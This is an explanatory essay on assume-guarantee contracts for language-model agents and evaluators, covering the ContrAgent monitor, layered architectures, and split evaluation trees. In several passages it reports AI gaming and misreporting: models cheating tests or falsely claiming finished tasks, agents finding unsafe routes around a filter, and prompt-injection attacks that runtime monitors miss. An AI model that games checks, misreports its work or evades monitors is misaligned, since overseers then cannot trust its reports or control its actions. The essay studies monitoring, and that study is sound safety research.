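A contract for a language model can serve as a specification for its developers, and writing one requires no evidence about the model. It can also be the basis for a monitor, a program that checks a single run against the contract, during the run or afterwards, and needs only that run as evidence. Finally, it can support a proof about the whole system, in which other components rely on the model's guarantee. Such a proof requires the guarantee to hold in every run, or with a known probability.

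For safety properties, a monitor that can block actions closes much of this gap. If every action passes through the monitor, and it rejects any that would break the guarantee, then the language model and the monitor together satisfy the guarantee whatever the model proposes. A verifier can prove this from the monitor's code alone, but the proof assumes that every relevant action reaches the monitor and that the monitor's tests describe the outside world correctly.

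### Three verdicts on a refund

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor of this kind. It supervises agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, such as a program that issues refunds. ContrAgent ignores the model's internal reasoning and records the sequence of tool calls with their arguments and results. Contracts apply simple tests with definite answers to this record, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, how often it called it, or whether an amount exceeds a limit. Temporal operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually" combine the tests into requirements on the whole sequence.

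The assumption may mention only things the environment decides, such as tool results, user messages and permissions. The actions of other agents also count as part of the environment. The guarantee may mention the agent's own calls too. After each event, ContrAgent assigns the contract one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Idle | no continuation of the run can satisfy the assumption |
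| Fail | some continuation can satisfy the assumption, but none can satisfy the guarantee |
| Active | some continuation can satisfy the assumption, and some continuation can satisfy the guarantee |

One of the paper's examples is a contract with no assumption. Its guarantee requires the agent to obtain an approval, forbids refunds before the approval, and limits refunds to $42. The contract starts out active and is still active after the agent obtains the approval. If the agent then proposes a $50 refund, no continuation that includes this call can satisfy the guarantee, so the verdict is fail. ContrAgent checks the call before the refund program runs, so no money moves. It removes the rejected call from the record and tells the agent which contract the call would have broken, and the agent can try again. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that would break an assumption, but this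 doesn't undo anything the tool has already done.

The verdict during a run can differ from the verdict at the end. Suppose a contract assumes that a policy service always returns valid authorisations, and the agent exceeds its refund limit in the third step, so the verdict at that point is fail. If ContrAgent is only reviewing a recorded run and the service returns an invalid authorisation in the fifth step, the final verdict is idle, because the assumption was false of the complete run. The final verdict corresponds to "A implies G". Avoiding a fail verdict throughout the run corresponds to the stricter form, "G holds at least as long as A". Neither form requires the guarantee to last one step longer than the assumption, so a circular proof using these contracts would need another condition, such as that no single event breaks both.

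### Why "eventually" stays open

A monitor can report a violation of a safety guarantee as soon as it happens. It cannot do this for a liveness guarantee such as "after every refund, the agent eventually sends a confirmation", because the agent could always send the confirmation later. The contract therefore stays active as long as the session continues.

Once the session ends, a confirmation can no longer arrive, so a missing one becomes a failure. Xiao and colleagues prove that for safety guarantees, the two ways of checking agree on runs where the assumption holds, meaning the final verdict is fail exactly when the verdict was fail at some point during the run. For an unbounded "eventually", the final verdict can be fail even if every earlier verdict was active.

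ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent of any unfinished obligations at the end of the session. A contract can also require the confirmation to be the agent's next action, in which case the monitor rejects anything else. But this doesn't make the agent send the confirmation, and if the session ends right after the refund, only the final check finds the failure. A deadline of five seconds would work better, because it can expire even after the agent stops.

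### How well the monitor worked

Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. Each task comes with an explicit procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks per field. The researchers compared ContrAgent with including the procedure in the agent's instructions and with having a second language model judge every call:

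| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Longer procedures widened the gap. The agent with the procedure in its instructions completed 87% of the permitted tasks when there were one or two constraints, but only 18% when there were ten or more. When this agent used a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks it blocked fell from 94% to 45%. ContrAgent still blocked 98% with the weaker model, but the agent completed only 68% of the permitted tasks. This fits the division of work, in which the monitor ensures safety and the model has to make progress.

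When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs that broke the procedures, ContrAgent detected only about 75% of them. Recording the decisive event perfectly would have raised this by just 0.3 percentage points. Since the tests were rarely wrong, the researchers conclude that the contracts omitted some requirements. The monitor always gives the same verdict on the same run, but that verdict can be wrong.

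A monitor of tool calls also cannot block attacks that involve no malicious tool call. In a replay of recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in tool results, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks would have reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. Of the attacks they missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call.

The other two tests used ContrAgent to grade finished runs. On R-Judge, a set of 571 records labelled safe or unsafe, 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe, and it found 87% of the unsafe ones. Those it missed involved problems of meaning that its tests couldn't express. On τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the field, but it never also followed every checked rule in all four attempts at a task. This was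 mostly because of a single rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures for the three fields rise from zero to 59%, 26% and 19%. A compliance score therefore depends heavily on which rules the contract's writer considers important.

The SOPBench result is good evidence that explicit contracts can work better than instructions or a second model when a written procedure translates into tests on tool calls. A language model helped write the contracts and people reviewed them, so the result doesn't show that automatic translation is reliable. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers also work, so independent tests would be useful.

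### An argument for three layers

ContrAgent checks each contract separately and doesn't combine them into a guarantee for a larger system. Bensalem and colleagues propose an architecture that does. They argue that an agent needs three layers of checks, and that this follows from how agents operate, so better engineering of a single layer can't avoid it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Safe operation has three parts. The plan must match the user's intent and the applicable rules, the agent must be in a situation for which its designers certified it, and its movements must be physically safe.
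2. These parts depend on different information. The user's request and the rules are available before the agent observes the world. An estimate of the situation comes after observation but before action. Speeds, forces and positions become known only during the action.
3. Nobody can certify a property before the information it depends on is available.
4. A design with fewer than three independently certified stages therefore either leaves one part unchecked or recreates the three stages inside a single component.
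5. Contracts can connect the stages. Each layer's guarantee discharges the next layer's assumption, so the verifier can combine their success probabilities.

For example, suppose a caregiver asks a care robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The first layer rejects a plan that leaves out the water. The second cancels the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way. The third stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. If the robot can't finish the plan safely, the lower layers report this to the first layer, which makes a new plan.

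The weak point is the step from three kinds of information to three layers. A single monitor that runs from the caregiver's request to the robot's last movement would receive all the information and could check each property as soon as it had what it needed. If this monitor contains the three stages, as Bensalem and colleagues would reply, then "structurally required" means only that some checks have to happen later than others, which almost any designer would accept. Requiring separate teams to certify separate components needs its own justification, such as easier auditing or replacement. Three layers also suit robots better than other agents, since an agent that issues refunds has no speed or force to control.

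The paper's probability bounds don't assume that the layers fail independently. The simplest is the additive bound from the previous section. Another, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, is wrong as stated. Suppose all three layers fail in the same 10% of runs and only then. The additive bound gives a success rate of at least 70%, and adding 10% for each of the three pairs raises this to 100%, although the system succeeds only 90% of the time. Adding back just two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, which here is exactly 90%. The error matters because several layers may use the same language model, and Bensalem and colleagues warn that this could make them fail together.

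The paper presents the architecture as a position to debate and reports no experiment with it. It also limits the architecture to single agents. A team of agents would need a further check on messages between agents, since the first layer only checks whether the plan matches what one human user authorised.

### Teams that learn their contracts

Contracts for teams are more developed in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The components are policies, which are learned rules for choosing actions. Most policies are much simpler than language models, but their designers also have to judge them largely by sampling their behaviour.

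*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) uses a state machine to describe a team's task as a series of events. In one example, a knight, a king and a rook move through a maze as they would in chess, pressing plates to open gates until the king reaches a throne. Each event has a contract with a time limit and a required probability of success. The contract also specifies which event the team attempts next and tracks whether its own event is still to come, due now or no longer needed. The algorithm assigns an agent to each event, trains the agent, measures its success rate, and reassigns the event if the rate is too low. When the king performed poorly on one route through the maze, the algorithm switched the team to another route and gave some of the events there to the knight and the rook.

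A policy satisfies its contract only if it succeeds with at least the required probability from every state in which its event could begin. The chance of completing a fixed series of events is therefore at least the product of the required probabilities, whether or not the errors are related. For the six events on the final route, the measured success rates multiply to about 96%. But these rates were estimated from trial runs, and Klukas and Neary note that they don't certify the worst case.

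In three small grid worlds, with five training runs each, the finished teams succeeded in every evaluation episode. The competing methods were less consistent and needed about 7 to 11 times as much training time, though their episodes were sometimes a little shorter because agents in the contract-based teams take turns.

Taking turns also makes the composition theorem easy to prove. Only the agents assigned to the current event act, and the theory assumes the others can wait without interfering. Two agents that constantly respond to each other would violate these conditions. The designer must also supply the state machine for the team's task.

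*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows circular dependence between agents. Each agent has a safety obligation and may assume that all the others meet theirs, while a filter removes actions that could break the agent's own obligation. The first-violation argument can justify this circular reasoning under the "one step longer" condition, but because the obligations are safety properties, the argument can't establish that the team eventually finishes its task.

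### No general framework yet

Dantas and colleagues found no study that offers a compositional framework for arbitrary multi-agent systems, and they list assume-guarantee contracts between agents as a direction for future research. The two multi-agent verification studies in their review each model the whole system as a single state machine, which brings back the state explosion that decomposition is meant to avoid. AgentVerify, one of these two, and AgentProof, a third study, argue for compositional specifications, which state separate requirements for matters such as memory, tool use and human approval. In the algebra of contracts, this is closer to conjunction, which combines several views of one component, than to composition, which combines different components.

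The survey's main search ended on 29 May 2026, and one reviewer made the initial selection. When the researchers repeated the search in September as a check, they found 11 eligible studies they had missed, ten of which were published before the main search. The survey's negative finding is therefore weaker evidence than one might expect from 38 studies.

More recent work on contracts doesn't fill the gap. Xiao and colleagues leave the composition of contracts between agents to future research, and Klukas and Neary rely on agents taking turns. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) comes closest to using a contract in a proof, but it develops its method for one agent under one contract.

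In their system, the agent must attach a formal proof to every tool call, showing that the call keeps to the contract in every case that a model of the tools allows. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and only then makes the call. In one example, a travel agency's agent books a family's trip within a budget of 2,000 euros. It may choose the hotels and the order of payments, as long as it proves that each booking, including fees, stays within the budget. The researchers show that the contract's constraints always hold, however the agent behaves, provided that the Airlock controls all of the agent's access to the outside world and the model of the tools is accurate. The result doesn't guarantee that the trip gets booked, so the contract expires after 30 days and the family gets its deposit back.

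The travel contract also requires that the hotels suit a family, which no formula can capture. Both sides therefore agree in advance on a language model and a prompt that will rate each hotel from photos and reviews, and the contract requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent can then prove that a hotel's recorded rating is high enough, but this shows that the hotel suits a family only if the model's rating is accurate.

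## Writing a contract for an evaluation subtask

In the travel contract, both sides accept a language model's rating of each hotel as a single step. For a larger judgement, such as whether a research review supports its conclusion, a single rating gives an evaluator little to check. Splitting the judgement produces smaller answers that are easier to check, but the evaluator then needs a reason to believe that the overall judgement is correct if the smaller answers are.

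### Earlier ways of splitting a judgement

Two proposals from 2018 shaped later work. In iterated amplification, by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of a model. Developers train the model to produce the combined answers directly. The person then uses the improved model on harder questions. In recursive reward modeling, by Leike and colleagues, people judge a model's work with help from other models already trained on easier evaluation tasks. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) groups both with factored cognition, which splits a task into many mostly independent pieces.

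Subtasks are not always independent, and many systems have no place to record how one relies on another. *Designing Algorithms Empowered by Language Models* (2024) describes a common pattern in which a program solves each subtask by combining its children's answers, without any information about the other subtasks.

Some recent systems write down part of a contract. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model that hands pieces of a task to copies of itself. Before a copy starts, the parent writes a short list of weighted success criteria, which then stays fixed. This list resembles a guarantee, but the system has no counterpart to an assumption. The same model later scores the copy's work against the list. An incomplete attempt scores zero, and any other attempt gets the weighted average of its scores on the criteria. The trained system beat earlier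 recursive agents by an average of 5.38 points on one benchmark and 13.14 on another. These benchmarks test whether agents complete tasks, so the gains don't show that such a system would judge other work correctly.

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) comes closer. Its contracts specify when an agent may call a helper, how the helper should solve the task and what it should return. No published paper appears to apply assume-guarantee rules to recursive evaluation, although essays or forum posts may have done so. The obligations, contract fields and worked example below are therefore inferences from the theory, and nobody has tested them as an evaluation method.

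### Three obligations

The three conditions of Abadi and Lamport's Composition Principle translate into three obligations for an evaluation tree:

1. At every split, the children's guarantees together imply the node's guarantee.
2. At every split, the node's assumptions and the siblings' guarantees together imply each child's assumptions.
3. Every leaf, meaning a subtask that nobody splits further, meets its contract.

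Often the children at a split rely on one another in one direction only, because one subtask produces an answer and another uses it. The evaluator can then list them so that each child relies only on the node's assumptions and on children earlier in the list. In this case, the non-circular rule is enough to show that every node meets its contract:

1. The leaves meet their contracts by the third obligation.
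2. Take a node whose children all meet their contracts, and suppose that the node's assumptions are true.
3. The first child relies only on the node's assumptions, so its guarantee holds. The second child may also rely on the first child's guarantee, so its own guarantee holds too, and so on down the list.
4. All the children's guarantees hold, so the node's guarantee follows by the first obligation.
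5. The same argument applies one level higher, until it reaches the original question.

If two children each need the other's answer, neither can come first in the list, and the argument stops at step 3.

An evaluator can also combine the answers badly. The simplest way to handle this is to treat the combining step as one more child, listed last, which assumes that the other children's guarantees hold.

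### Five reports of a fall in deaths

Suppose an AI system has written a medical review that cites five trial reports and concludes that a drug reduces deaths by 20%. An evaluator must decide whether the reports support this conclusion. The evaluator may answer "supported" only if the combined estimate from the trials is a reduction of at least 20% and the 95% confidence interval, a standard range of uncertainty around the estimate, excludes no effect.

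The evaluator assumes that the reports are genuine and splits the question into three subtasks:

| Subtask | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Data | the reports are genuine | a table gives the patients and deaths in each group, as reported |
| Quality | the reports are genuine | each trial assigned patients to treatment at random and counted deaths the same way in both groups |
| Statistics | the table is accurate, the trials are sound, and the trials are independent | the combined estimate and its interval are correct |

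The first obligation holds because the evaluator only has to compare the estimate and interval with the two conditions for "supported". The second fails because no sibling guarantees that the trials are independent, and the evaluator's own assumption doesn't cover independence either. The data subtask guarantees only an accurate table, and the quality subtask guarantees only sound trials.

For example, suppose each of five reports describes 500 treated patients, of whom 40 died, and 500 untreated patients, of whom 50 died. Together they give 200 deaths among 2,500 treated patients and 250 among 2,500 untreated patients. The estimated risk of death is 20% lower with treatment, with an interval from 4% to 33%, so the answer is "supported".

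Now suppose that three of the reports, published by different research teams, describe the same patients. Then there are only three trials, with 120 deaths among 1,500 treated patients and 150 among 1,500 untreated ones. The estimate is still a fall of 20%, but the interval now runs from a fall of 36% to a rise of about 1%. That range includes no effect, so "supported" is the wrong answer. Nobody made a mistake on any subtask. The data table matches the reports, the trials are sound, and the calculation is correct for independent trials.

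To repair the split, the evaluator could have the data subtask also guarantee that reports on the same patients appear as a single trial, add a fourth subtask to check for overlap, or have the statistics subtask use a method that allows for overlap. If none of these is practical, the evaluator can add independence to the node's own assumptions, and whoever uses the node's answer then has to justify that assumption.

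A fourth subtask would be the missing component that the quotient describes, so its contract has to cover what the statistics subtask assumes. Damera and colleagues call such requirements "preservation obligations". An instruction such as "check whether these trials support the claim" omits these obligations.

### The fields of the contract

A complete contract for the statistics subtask might look like this, after the evaluator has replaced "independent" with a more precise condition:

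| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and scope | What effect on deaths do the cited trials show when combined? Unpublished trials are out of scope. |
| Assumptions about inputs | The table matches the reports. The trials are sound. No patient appears in more than one trial. |
| Guarantee | The estimate and the 95% interval follow from the table by a named method. |
| Permitted error | The answer is wrong in at most 1% of cases in which the assumptions hold. |
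| Evidence | The table, the calculation and the code that performed it. |
| If an assumption fails | Name the assumption, show the evidence against it, and give no estimate. |

Researchers are less likely to publish trials that found no benefit, so an estimate from five published reports may be too favourable. The contract's scope stops a parent from treating the answer as a statement about all trials of the drug, but it doesn't correct the bias.

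An assumption or guarantee should refer to things the evaluator can observe. Trial reports don't show patients' names, so the data reviewer can't directly confirm that no patient appears twice, but can compare registration numbers, hospitals and recruitment dates. The data subtask could therefore guarantee that no two trials in the table share a registration number, or share a hospital during overlapping recruitment periods. This is stricter than necessary, because two trials can recruit different patients at one hospital. Damera and colleagues also accept a stricter requirement when they rewrite their robot controller's requirement in terms of signals the controller receives. Their software checks that the new requirement refines the quotient, but here a person has to judge whether the observable condition is strong enough.

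It also helps to record what makes each condition hold. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes the contract a language model call needs from the one the surrounding program enforces. It ranks constraints at three levels, from lowest to highest: those stated only in the prompt, those checked by code, and those enforced by limits on the model's capabilities. "Merge duplicate reports" is at the lowest level if it is only an instruction to the data reviewer. A program that rejects any table with a repeated registration number would raise part of it to the middle level.

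#### Permitted error

When a task is split, the errors permitted in its parts have to fit within the error permitted for the parent task. Under the additive bound, if the parent's limit is 5%, the data, quality and statistics subtasks and the combining step could each have a limit of 1%, with 1% to spare. *Agent Contracts* (2026) applies a similar rule to resources: the subtasks' combined budgets may not exceed the parent's.

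Showing that a child stays within a small error rate takes many tests. Damera and colleagues give a formula for the most favourable case, in which all N independent tests succeed. The true error rate is then at most 1 − β^(1/N), with confidence 1 − β. At 95% confidence, 30 successes give a bound of 9.5%, and a bound of 1% takes 299 successes. A tree with three levels of splits and four children at each split has 64 leaves. If the whole tree may err 5% of the time, each leaf may err only about 0.08% of the time, even if the combining steps never fail. Every kind of leaf would then need about 3,800 tests with no failures.

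#### Reporting a failed assumption

Without the last field, a statistician who notices that three reports describe the same patients can only give a misleading estimate or refuse, which looks like a failure to do the work. With the field, the statistician can report separately to the parent that the split was wrong, just as Xiao and colleagues' monitor distinguishes a failed assumption from a broken guarantee. The parent can then change the subtasks or pass the problem upwards. The report has to include evidence, because an evaluator could otherwise avoid any difficult question by claiming that an assumption had failed.

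The reports also help identify who caused an error. In Damera and colleagues' experiments, a component is responsible for breaking its guarantee only if its assumption had held until then. If the delegated component broke its neighbour's assumption first, it is also responsible for the neighbour's failure. By the same rule, a wrong estimate caused by duplicate patients is the data reviewer's fault if the data contract required merging them. If no contract required it, whoever split the question is at fault.

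### Checking one split or the whole subtree

The first two obligations concern only the contracts of a node and its children. For the drug review, a local check means reading four contracts. The checker doesn't need the trial reports, the table or the calculation, and can find the missing guarantee before anyone starts on the subtasks. To inspect the subtree instead, the checker would have to read all the work, down to the leaves.

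| Problem | Local check | Inspection of the subtree |
|---|---|---|
| No sibling guarantees that the trials are independent | finds it | finds it if the inspector notices the overlap |
| The children's permitted errors exceed the parent's | finds it | finds it if the inspector also reads the contracts |
| The statistician relies on independence, but the contract doesn't mention it | misses it | can find it in the calculation |
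| The data reviewer promised to merge duplicates but overlooked one | misses it | can find it in the reports |
| The data reviewer takes "independent" to mean "by different research teams" | misses it unless the contract defines the word | can find it in the table |

The tree with 64 leaves has 21 splits, so the local checks consist of 21 small comparisons of five contracts each. This is much less reading than 64 pieces of detailed work, and most of it need not be repeated. If someone replaces the statistician with another who meets the same contract, every local check remains valid. But the local checks show only that the answer at the top is correct if the leaves meet their contracts.

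Testing each subtask separately doesn't fully close this gap. A tester who gives the statistics subtask clean tables from unrelated trials will never see what it does with duplicate patients. More generally, Damera and colleagues prove that when tests replace a component's neighbours with ideal stand-ins, no number of tests can distinguish some components that break the system from others that don't. An audit should therefore include the tables that the data reviewers produce.

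### What experiments on split judgements have found

Researchers have compared split judgements with single ones, although none of the experiments described here tested assumptions between subtasks.

*SESSE* (2026) replaces one overall comparison of two answers with a set of narrower questions, derived from mistakes the judging model made on earlier examples. On the benchmark RewardBench, capable judges showed no significant difference in accuracy between the two methods. In one setting, the split version needed about 282 model calls per example instead of one. Capable judges did equally well in a setting that would need fewer calls, about 56 if the same proportion holds. The narrower questions did worse on reasoning and code, where the evaluator has to follow a derivation or run a program from start to finish. Splitting the comparison also showed which criteria a judgement depended on and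 exposed errors in the benchmark.

Results were more favourable for legal questions. *Thomson* (2026) describes a judge that checks an answer against separate criteria for correctness and completeness. A model that gave one overall score agreed only weakly with four legal experts, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.37 on two measures, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Thomson* reports that the separate criteria closed most of the gap between this level of agreement and the agreement among human experts. But a program derived the criteria from a reference answer to each question, which an evaluator doesn't have for an open question.

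*HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on administrative work in healthcare, audits the grading of individual subtasks. A language model grades 521 of the benchmark's subtasks. Two people independently reviewed each of 60 graded subtasks, half of which the model had passed and half failed. They agreed with the model in 112 of 120 reviews (93.3%).

This figure slightly understates the model's reliability. Four of the eight disagreements with the model come from the four subtasks on which the two reviewers disagreed with each other, since one of them had to disagree with the model each time. The other four must come from two subtasks on which both reviewers contradicted the model. The reviewers agreed with each other on 56 subtasks, so the model's error rate on those is about 3.6%, if the reviewers were right. Even at that rate, the additive bound reaches 100% with 28 subtasks.

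People may find it harder to see what a split leaves out than to judge the pieces it contains. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a language model split short texts into separate claims. Two annotators rated how well each claim matched the text and counted the missing claims. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.74, and their counts 0.58. A language model judge's agreement with people was slightly higher on missing claims (0.68) than on quality (0.60). This was a small test of a simpler task, but checking the first obligation also involves looking for omissions.

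These results give better support for splitting a judgement to see where it might be wrong than for splitting it just to make it more accurate, which they don't justify.

### When a guarantee is vague

The theory of contracts treats a guarantee as a set of behaviours, so every behaviour either satisfies it or doesn't. "The trials are sound" is too vague to define such a set. Two reviewers may disagree about a trial in which many patients dropped out, and the statistician may have a third standard in mind. The second obligation then appears to hold only because both contracts use the word "sound".

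One reply is to state part of the guarantee formally. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng et al., 2026) does this for judgements about AI agents. A language model breaks a request into small questions about what the agent did, answers those that a program can't read directly from the record, and writes logical rules that combine the answers. A solver then checks whether the rules are satisfied.

In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris that costs at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750 but books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The solver accepts the cost and rejects the dates. The solver performs the combining step, so the first obligation becomes a calculation.

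Zhou and colleagues compared this with a model that gives one overall judgement and with a model that can write and run its own checks in the programming language Python. All three methods used Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over seven agents, their accuracy was:

| Benchmark | Overall judgement | With Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe behaviour) | 60% | 66% | 76% |
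| VitaBench (users' constraints) | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Deceivers (fabricated results) | 65% | 75% | 94% |

These are large gains, but the reference answers came from a majority vote of three language models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself. The figures therefore measure agreement with other models, and an error the models share would count as correct. Zhou and colleagues also report that most remaining mistakes came from splitting the request badly or misreading the record, neither of which the solver can detect.

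For the drug review, an evaluator could formalise the condition that no registration number appears twice and the rule for when to answer "supported". The evaluator would still have to judge whether the way patients dropped out makes a trial unsound. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect many such judgements to remain after a question is split into subtasks. They argue that a split is still useful if each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the original question, and they consider it an open question how often this is true of the safety research they discuss.

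### When nobody can find the false answer

A split can satisfy the first obligation and still be useless to the evaluator. Suppose x is the product of two huge prime numbers. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the range that would contain its smallest factor into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. If all ten claims were true, x would be prime. One of them is false, but neither the debater nor an honest opponent can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and notes that it also arose in earlier experiments.

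Their protocol doesn't require the opponent to find the false claim. It has two models, a prover and an estimator:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. The prover splits the question into subclaims, and the estimator gives a joint probability for their answers, which covers how they depend on one another.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right. It earns a reward if the new probabilities differ from the old one in the direction it predicted, and loses the same amount if they differ in the other direction.
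4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two models repeat the process on it.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

In the example, the estimator can assign probabilities as if exactly one of the ten claims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero. The prover can't locate the false claim either, so it can't find a probability far from the truth, and it earns very little.

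An honest prover can lose in the same way if its argument depends on many delicate steps, so the protocol needs arguments to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each child's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the parent's answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the children's errors are related. If the parent's answer is "yes" only when all q children's answers are "yes", ρ can be as high as q, which is the additive bound again. But if the question is whether most of 12 trials favour a drug, and eight do, the majority disappears only if at least two of those eight are wrong. If each is wrong with probability ε, this happens with probability at most 4ε, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 for 1,200 trials in the same proportions.

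Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can answer all the subclaims and its splits are stable. They also prove that, with limited extra computation, an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's reward low on average even if the splits are unstable. The protocol may therefore reject a true claim that has no stable argument. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which also defined stability differently.

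The results concern average rewards during training, so an evaluation contract can't use them to certify the answer to any particular question. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The paper reports no experiments. The protocol also assumes a fixed procedure for computing the parent's answer from the children's. This procedure is obvious for primes and majorities, but someone judging a drug review has to decide how much each trial should count.

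Bowkis and colleagues consider this last problem especially serious when the evidence is correlated. In one of their examples, ten papers each give evidence that a new AI system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. The evidence looks strong if the papers are independent, but all ten may rely on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave. Papers can also be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent, so comparing them two at a time isn't enough. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for splitting judgements can't recombine such answers satisfactorily, and suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where Bayesian networks are used to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. A contract that assumes independence lets the parent see that the assumption needs checking, but doesn't help anyone recognise a shared theory that nobody has doubted.

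### Answers that meet only the letter of the contract

Suppose the quality contract requires a reviewer to check whether each report describes its trial as randomised. The reviewer can search for the word "randomised", find it five times and answer "yes", even though one trial assigned patients by the day of the week. The answer meets the contract, but the statistician needs trials that actually assigned patients at random.

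Model evaluators may do this often if their training rewards them for satisfying a checker. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible tasks in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the underlying pressure to persist. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are those they tend to miss.

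Enforcing a narrow rule more strictly can also lead agents to behave unsafely in other ways. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a filter blocked 94% of agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

Lyu and colleagues fix the criteria before the work starts, so the parent can't change them to suit the answer it receives. The child can still tailor its answer to the criteria, however. Lyu and colleagues found that criteria written by an untrained model helped little, so they trained the model to write criteria that score successful attempts higher than failed ones, using an outside check to determine which attempts had succeeded. They didn't use the final task reward for this training because the same model writes the criteria and does the work, so its scores could rise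 without any real improvement.

An evaluator could use the same method for the quality subtask by collecting trials that experts have already examined in detail and testing whether the contract separates the sound ones from the others. The contract could also require stronger evidence, such as the passage describing how the researchers assigned patients. The evaluator could inspect a random sample of complete subtrees as well, because a reviewer who knows that nobody reads the evidence has little reason to look beyond the wording.

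All three measures need someone who can recognise a sound trial. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying questions that experts can answer and non-experts cannot, because the experts' answers then show whether a method helps the non-experts. On questions that experts also tend to get wrong, the outside check and the audit could both approve the same mistaken answers.

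## When evaluators rely on one another

In the evaluation trees of the previous section, the children at each split could be ordered so that each relied only on earlier ones. Evaluators often rely on one another in both directions, as when two reviewers sign the same approval or two specialists correct each other's drafts. Whether this circular reliance can support a conclusion depends on its form. The conditions for soundness have been proved for components whose behaviour is a sequence of states. They are only analogies for people and language models until somebody shows that the evaluators' work has that structure.

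### Two reviewers who each presume the other has checked

Suppose a company releases a change to its payment system only if two reviewers approve it. Anna approves because she assumes that Ben has tested the code, and Ben approves because he assumes that Anna has. Each could describe their approval with the contract "if the other approval is sound, so is mine." Both contracts hold even when the code is unsafe and both approvals are unsound, because each contract's assumption is then false.

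This is the loop without delay, like the two wires that instantly copy each other, and no argument can resolve the circularity. The problem remains without the hardware analogy, because two conditional statements that each assume what the other concludes don't prove either conclusion.

A delay alone doesn't help. Suppose the company lets each reviewer approve only after the other's approval is on record. The first approval would then need an earlier one, so neither reviewer ever approves, which blocks safe changes as well as unsafe ones. One reviewer has to test the code without relying on the other, and then the non-circular rule is enough.

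The company may prefer that both test the code, so each can catch what the other misses. How much this helps depends on whether their errors are independent. Researchers have measured how far language models' errors depart from independence.

### How often model evaluators make the same mistake

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The main test used 1,000 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, and the most common human label counted as correct. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong together on fewer than one pair, but they were all wrong on 51. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

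If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. Here r was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, depending on the dataset.

Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because a third of the pairs came from those that annotators disagreed on most. But when Kohli grouped the pairs by level of disagreement, disagreement explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with finer groups.

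*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In both studies, a majority vote did little or nothing to improve on the best model:

| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
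| Kohli, main set of sentence pairs | 72.0% | 71.8% |
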